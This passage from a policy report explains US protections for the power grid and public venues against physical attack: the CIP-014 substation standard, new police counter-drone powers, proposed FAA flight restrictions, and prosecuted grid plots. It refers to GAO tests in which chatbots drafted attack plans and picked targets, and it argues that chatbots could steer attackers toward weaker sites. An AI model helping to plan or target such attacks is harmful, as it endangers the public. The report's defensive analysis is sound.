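
If nobody notices an attacker in time and controls on chemicals don't stop the attack, only the protections at the target are left. Some of these work by accident, like the high walls that one of GAO's plans didn't account for. Others depend on owners' legal duties and police powers.

Large substations have the oldest and firmest protection under American law, with a federal security standard in place since 2014. Local police have had the power to stop drones for less than a year. In 2016, Congress asked for a rule on flights over critical infrastructure, but the rule has only been proposed.

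### How the substation standard works

A substation connects power lines and changes the voltage of the electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the security standards for the most important substations and puts them to an industry vote. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order a new standard and has to approve it.

The physical security standard, CIP-014, began with a FERC order on March 7, 2014, that gave NERC 90 days to propose one. NERC took 77 days, according to FERC (2014), which approved the standard that November. *FERC Approves NERC Physical Security Standard* (2014), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the aim as protecting the most critical facilities to make the grid less vulnerable to physical attack.

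A facility is critical because of the effect its loss would have. Troutman Energy Report (2026) quotes the standard's purpose, which is to protect sites whose loss could cause "instability, uncontrolled separation, or Cascading". In a cascade, one failure overloads other equipment, which fails in turn, and the blackout spreads. In an uncontrolled separation, the grid breaks into pieces that may not have enough power of their own.

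The owner of a transmission network has to work through several steps:

1. Study which of its substations could cause that kind of failure, and repeat the study periodically.
2. Have an independent party check the result.
3. Assess how someone might attack each critical site.
4. Write a security plan for the site and have it reviewed independently too.

Primary control centers, from which operators run the critical substations, are also covered.

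The test leaves out a substation whose loss would black out a town without disturbing the wider grid, so that spending goes to the sites whose loss would do wider damage. If a security upgrade costs $2 million per site, a company with 200 substations, four of them critical, would spend $8 million to protect the four or $400 million to protect them all, which customers would eventually pay. If upgrading the four pushes an attacker toward one of the other 196, the attack still happens, but the worst result is a local blackout instead of a regional one.

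The standard does more to limit the size of a disaster than to reduce the number of attacks. GAO has not said which substations the chatbots named in its grid scenarios, and a substation in a major city doesn't necessarily meet the standard's test.

### What regulators decided after 2022

In December 2022, the year of the attack on the grid in Moore County, North Carolina, FERC ordered NERC to reconsider the standard. NERC's *Project Update With PJM* (2025), a slide presentation, attributes the order to an increase in reports of physical attacks on substations. More reports can mean more attacks, but companies may also report more carefully when the subject is in the news. FERC asked whether the standard covered the right sites, whether the risk studies were good enough, and whether every transmission substation in the main grid should have a minimum level of protection.

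NERC decided that the standard's coverage was right but that the companies' studies were inadequate. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from the operator of Ontario's grid, explains that companies had been doing the studies inconsistently and that some had not supplied enough technical work to justify their decisions. The rest of the standard depends on this first step, because a company that wrongly concludes that a substation isn't critical has no duty under CIP-014 to write a plan for it.

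The new version, CIP-014-4, therefore concentrates on the studies. Companies must write down their methods, coordinate when they share a site, and consider what would happen if an attack affected facilities close to each other. They must also run two kinds of simulation. A steady-state study tests whether the remaining lines can carry the load once the grid has settled down. A grid that passes it might still fail the dynamic study, which simulates the first moments after the loss, when generators can fall out of step with one another.

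IESO says the requirements for threat assessments, security plans and outside reviews stay substantially the same, so the new version still has each company design its own protection and adds no common minimum. The industry seems content with that. RTO Insider's *CIP-014*, a page of short news items from a trade publication, reports that panelists at a FERC and NERC conference opposed mandatory minimum rules for critical facilities.

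They have a reasonable case, since a measure that makes sense at one site may be useless at another. But unlike better studies, a minimum would cover substations that matter a great deal to the people they supply and very little to the stability of the grid. Attacking one of those might be enough for someone who wants to cause economic harm in one city.

FERC (2026) approved CIP-014-4 on September 10, only six weeks after NERC submitted it, but the earlier work was slow. The first draft appeared in May 2024, and the final ballot closed in June 2026 with about 80% in favor. Companies will have until October 1, 2028 to comply, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), a consultant's commentary. The deadline falls nearly six years after FERC asked its questions.

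The wait leaves a smaller gap than the one in chemical security, where nothing mandatory replaced the facility program when it lapsed. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025), a draft from the year before approval, would keep the old version in force until the new one replaces it. It would also require companies to finish their first new study by the day the standard takes effect and repeat it within 36 months.

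### Spare capacity and repairs

Fences and guards are meant to keep attackers out. Spare capacity and quick repairs don't prevent attacks, so the earlier arithmetic, which counted attacks, left them out. But GAO's grid scenario was about economic harm, and an attack that hardly interrupts the power supply does little of that. Spare capacity and quick repairs are therefore also barriers against economic harm.

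Even if an attacker gets past every guard and fence, backup lines and spare parts can keep the damage small. A rough measure of a blackout is the number of customers without power multiplied by the hours they wait. An attack that cut off 50,000 customers for four days would cause 4.8 million customer-hours of outage. If other lines could take over most of the load, perhaps only 10,000 customers would be cut off. If crews also had the parts to restore power within a day, the total would fall to 240,000 customer-hours, or 5% of the original figure.

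The risk studies under CIP-014 also measure spare capacity, in effect, because a substation is less critical when nearby substations can carry its load. A company could therefore make its grid safer by building another power line instead of another wall, and the line would also help after a storm.

Repairs depend on replacement equipment, especially transformers, the large machines that change the voltage. In August 2026, an executive order declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the main power grid. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026) explains that the order covers equipment at 69,000 volts and above, as well as software and suppliers' remote access.

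The order addresses the risk that a foreign supplier could interfere with the equipment, which is a different danger from a rifle or a drone. It might slow repairs after a physical attack, at least for a while, because a company with fewer suppliers will wait longer for a replacement if the remaining ones are busy. If the order leads to more production at home, repairs could eventually become quicker. Which effect is larger will depend on how strictly the government applies the order and how fast other manufacturers can expand.

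Some attacks on the grid succeed. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Canadian Man Sentenced to 25 Years for Destruction of Energy Facilities* describes Cameron Monte Smith, who pleaded guilty to destroying energy facilities in North Dakota and South Dakota. The North Dakota attack, in May 2023, did more than $100,000 of damage to a substation. The court ordered him to pay $2.1 million in restitution. That is a large sum for a rural electric cooperative, but it is about a five-hundredth of the $1 billion in damage that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require for an incident to count as catastrophic.

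### Who may stop a drone

A power company can't legally shoot down a strange drone above a substation, because federal law prohibits destroying aircraft in flight, including drones. Taking over a drone's radio link, or even decoding its signals, can break other laws, such as the one against wiretapping.

For years only a few federal agencies were exempt from these prohibitions. DroneXL (2025) lists the Department of Defense, DHS, the FBI and the Secret Service. A police department protecting a stadium had to rely on one of them to come. Fox Rothschild (2026), a law firm, complains that the Justice Department published a flawed analysis of the issue and then refused to clarify it, which left the matter unresolved.

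Congress changed this with the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense law that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. State, local, tribal and territorial police, along with prison authorities, can now detect, track, seize, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. A summary of the bill by the airport association AAAE, *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement* (2025), lists key infrastructure, entertainment venues, stadiums and prisons among the places the bill was meant to protect.

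Officers need training and certification before they can use the new powers, and the FBI has set up a National Counter-UAS Training Center to provide them, according to Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law*. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, the official term for a drone and its controls.) The requirement is sensible because a disabled drone could fall on people or property. It also means that the law alone doesn't protect towns whose police have no trained officers yet.

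Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) reports that the same law renewed the federal agencies' own powers through 2028. Congress will have to act again to extend them, and the chemical facility program shows that a popular security measure can expire if lawmakers don't renew it.

The detailed rules came on July 1, 2026, when the Justice Department and DHS issued an interim final rule setting out how state and local agencies could operate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the use of radio, acted the next day. The FCC (2026) said the changes would help put counter-drone technology "in the hands of trained local law enforcement officials".

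Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, asked the FCC to reconsider part of this. CTIA argues that the FCC's staff departed from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, or drowning out a radio signal with a stronger one. The concern is understandable because phones and drones both depend on radio, and equipment that interferes with one may interfere with the other. If CTIA succeeds, the police could keep their powers under the Act but have fewer tools for using them.

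Even a well-equipped police force can't guard every site. One crew can guard a stadium for an evening, but watching a single substation for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four crews working 40 hours each, and there are a great many substations. Autonomy Global likewise sees the new arrangements as especially useful to teams securing one-off events rather than fixed facilities.

This does not fit GAO's plans well. The new law will probably help most at places that face a drone threat at a known time, but GAO's drone plan targeted the electrical grid, which faces the threat all year. The plan for the convention center used a vehicle instead of a drone.

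### A ten-year-old instruction on drone flights

Congress has also tried to keep drones away from sensitive sites. Section 2209 of a 2016 aviation law required a process for restricting drone flights over them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a proposal on May 6, 2026, almost ten years later. The public had until July 6 to comment, and no final rule appears to have followed.

A private company that wants a drone flight restriction over its site must now find a government body to sponsor the request, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). The FAA's proposed rule would let owners and operators apply directly, and it sets out who qualifies in each of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Applicants would have to show that the restriction is necessary for a purpose such as aviation safety or protecting people (FAA,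 2026).

A drone flight restriction would not physically stop a drone or give the site's owner any right to interfere with one, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, nevertheless called the proposed rule "a clear, effective tool to deter unauthorized drone activity" in the agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*.

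A flight restriction would presumably deter hobbyists, though it is unlikely to worry someone willing to spend life in prison for attacking a substation. Keeping hobbyists away would still help guards notice an attacker. Suppose that 1,000 harmless drones and one hostile one fly near a site each year. Guards who see 1,001 drones will soon stop paying attention. If a restriction keeps away 95% of the harmless ones, the guards see 51 and can take each of them seriously. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that certain commercial operators would still have permission to fly, so the benefit would be smaller at sites with a lot of legitimate traffic.

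The restriction also does little unless somebody can act on what the guards see. The owner can't interfere with the drone, so someone has to call trained police, who must be close by because a small drone can fly over a fence quickly.

### The Nashville plot

The best-documented recent plan for a drone attack on the American grid never tested any of these protections. Skyler Philippi, a 24-year-old from Columbia, Tennessee, pleaded guilty in federal court in September 2025 to trying to destroy an energy facility and to the attempted use of a weapon of mass destruction. The Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*, which is based on court documents, shows that the authorities became involved early.

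In June 2024 Philippi told an informant that he wanted to carry out a mass shooting. In July he discussed attacking substations with a second informant. By August he was in contact with an undercover FBI employee, and in September he scouted a substation and ordered explosives from the undercover team. Agents arrested him on November 2, near the site, with the drone switched on. Nashville Scene reports that the devices he meant to use were inert and came from the informants.

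Detection by informants stopped this attack. Informants have also helped to uncover many earlier plots. Here, detection began before Philippi had settled on the grid as his target. His need for materials then made it more effective, because he had to ask somebody for explosives and he asked the FBI. The simple formula for layers of defense leaves out this link because it treats detection and materials as separate numbers.

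A lack of skill would not necessarily have stopped him, since he built and test-flew the drone himself, according to Nashville Scene. It is impossible to know whether he could have obtained working explosives elsewhere or done much damage with them.

If the informants had missed him, the local police would have had no clear authority in November 2024 to bring down his drone, though the FBI would have. Today a trained Tennessee police force could do it if it knew where to deploy.

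The Justice Department's *Florida Man Sentenced to 20 Years* describes a second conspiracy case, in which Brandon Russell was sentenced for conspiring to destroy electrical facilities around Baltimore. Counting the attacks in the Dakotas, two plots ended in charges of conspiracy or attempt, and one attacker succeeded twice. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, especially since court records leave out anyone the police never identified.

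### Hotels and convention centers

None of these measures requires a hotel or convention center to guard against a vehicle bomb. CIP-014 binds companies that own or operate transmission networks. The SAFER SKIES Act gives powers to the police, and the FAA's proposal would let owners of certain sites ask for a restriction.

The United Kingdom legislated on venue security in 2025. Lawmakers who want to do the same elsewhere face a harder problem than the regulators of substations. A substation has few visitors and can keep strangers out, but a hotel's business depends on admitting them, along with their luggage and cars. A test for cascading failure identifies the few substations that matter most, but there is no equivalent for venues. Any large gathering could be a target, and it may last only a weekend.

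The substation standard still suggests a workable model. A law could require owners of the largest venues to assess their risks, get an independent review of the assessment, and write a plan, without requiring the same equipment in every building. It could also require more protection for a sold-out convention than for an ordinary day. That would suit the bomb plans GAO obtained, at least one of which was timed for large crowds. The cost would be easier to defend for a convention center than for a small hotel, which might have to choose between employing a guard and a night clerk.

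The obvious objection, which also applies to CIP-014, is that an attacker can choose a target just below the threshold. Diverting an attacker to a smaller substation at least makes a regional blackout less likely, but a building just below the threshold may hold almost as many people as one above it.

### In force, partial or planned

As of early December 2026, the federal measures stand as follows.

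| Measure | Status | GAO plans it could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Security plans for critical substations | In force | Both grid plans, if the standard covers the target |
| Better studies of which substations are critical | Approved, with compliance due in October 2028 | Both grid plans, indirectly |
| Federal agencies' power to stop drones | In force through 2028 | Drone plan |
| State and local police power to stop drones | Partial, because it depends on training | Drone plan |
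| Drone flight restrictions that private owners can request directly | Proposed | Drone plan, indirectly |

Three of the five items on the list concern drones, which appeared in only one of GAO's plans. Only the substation standard applies to the firearms plan, and nothing on the list applies to the two vehicle bombs.

That unevenness matters because attackers can choose their targets. The earlier invented example assumed that protection at the target lets through one attempt in five. Suppose this is the average of two equally common kinds of target, one that lets through 5% of attempts and one that lets through 35%. If attackers pick between them at random, the expected number of attacks with weak refusals stays at 5.4. If they all pick the easier kind, it rises to about 9.5, even though protection at each target is unchanged.

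A chatbot could push the figure in that direction by helping people choose targets, and all four of GAO's plans named specific ones. It could also choose badly, as one did in the plan that overlooked the walls. Owners and regulators can't count on such mistakes, so improving protection at the weakest sites will often prevent more attacks than adding another layer at the strongest.
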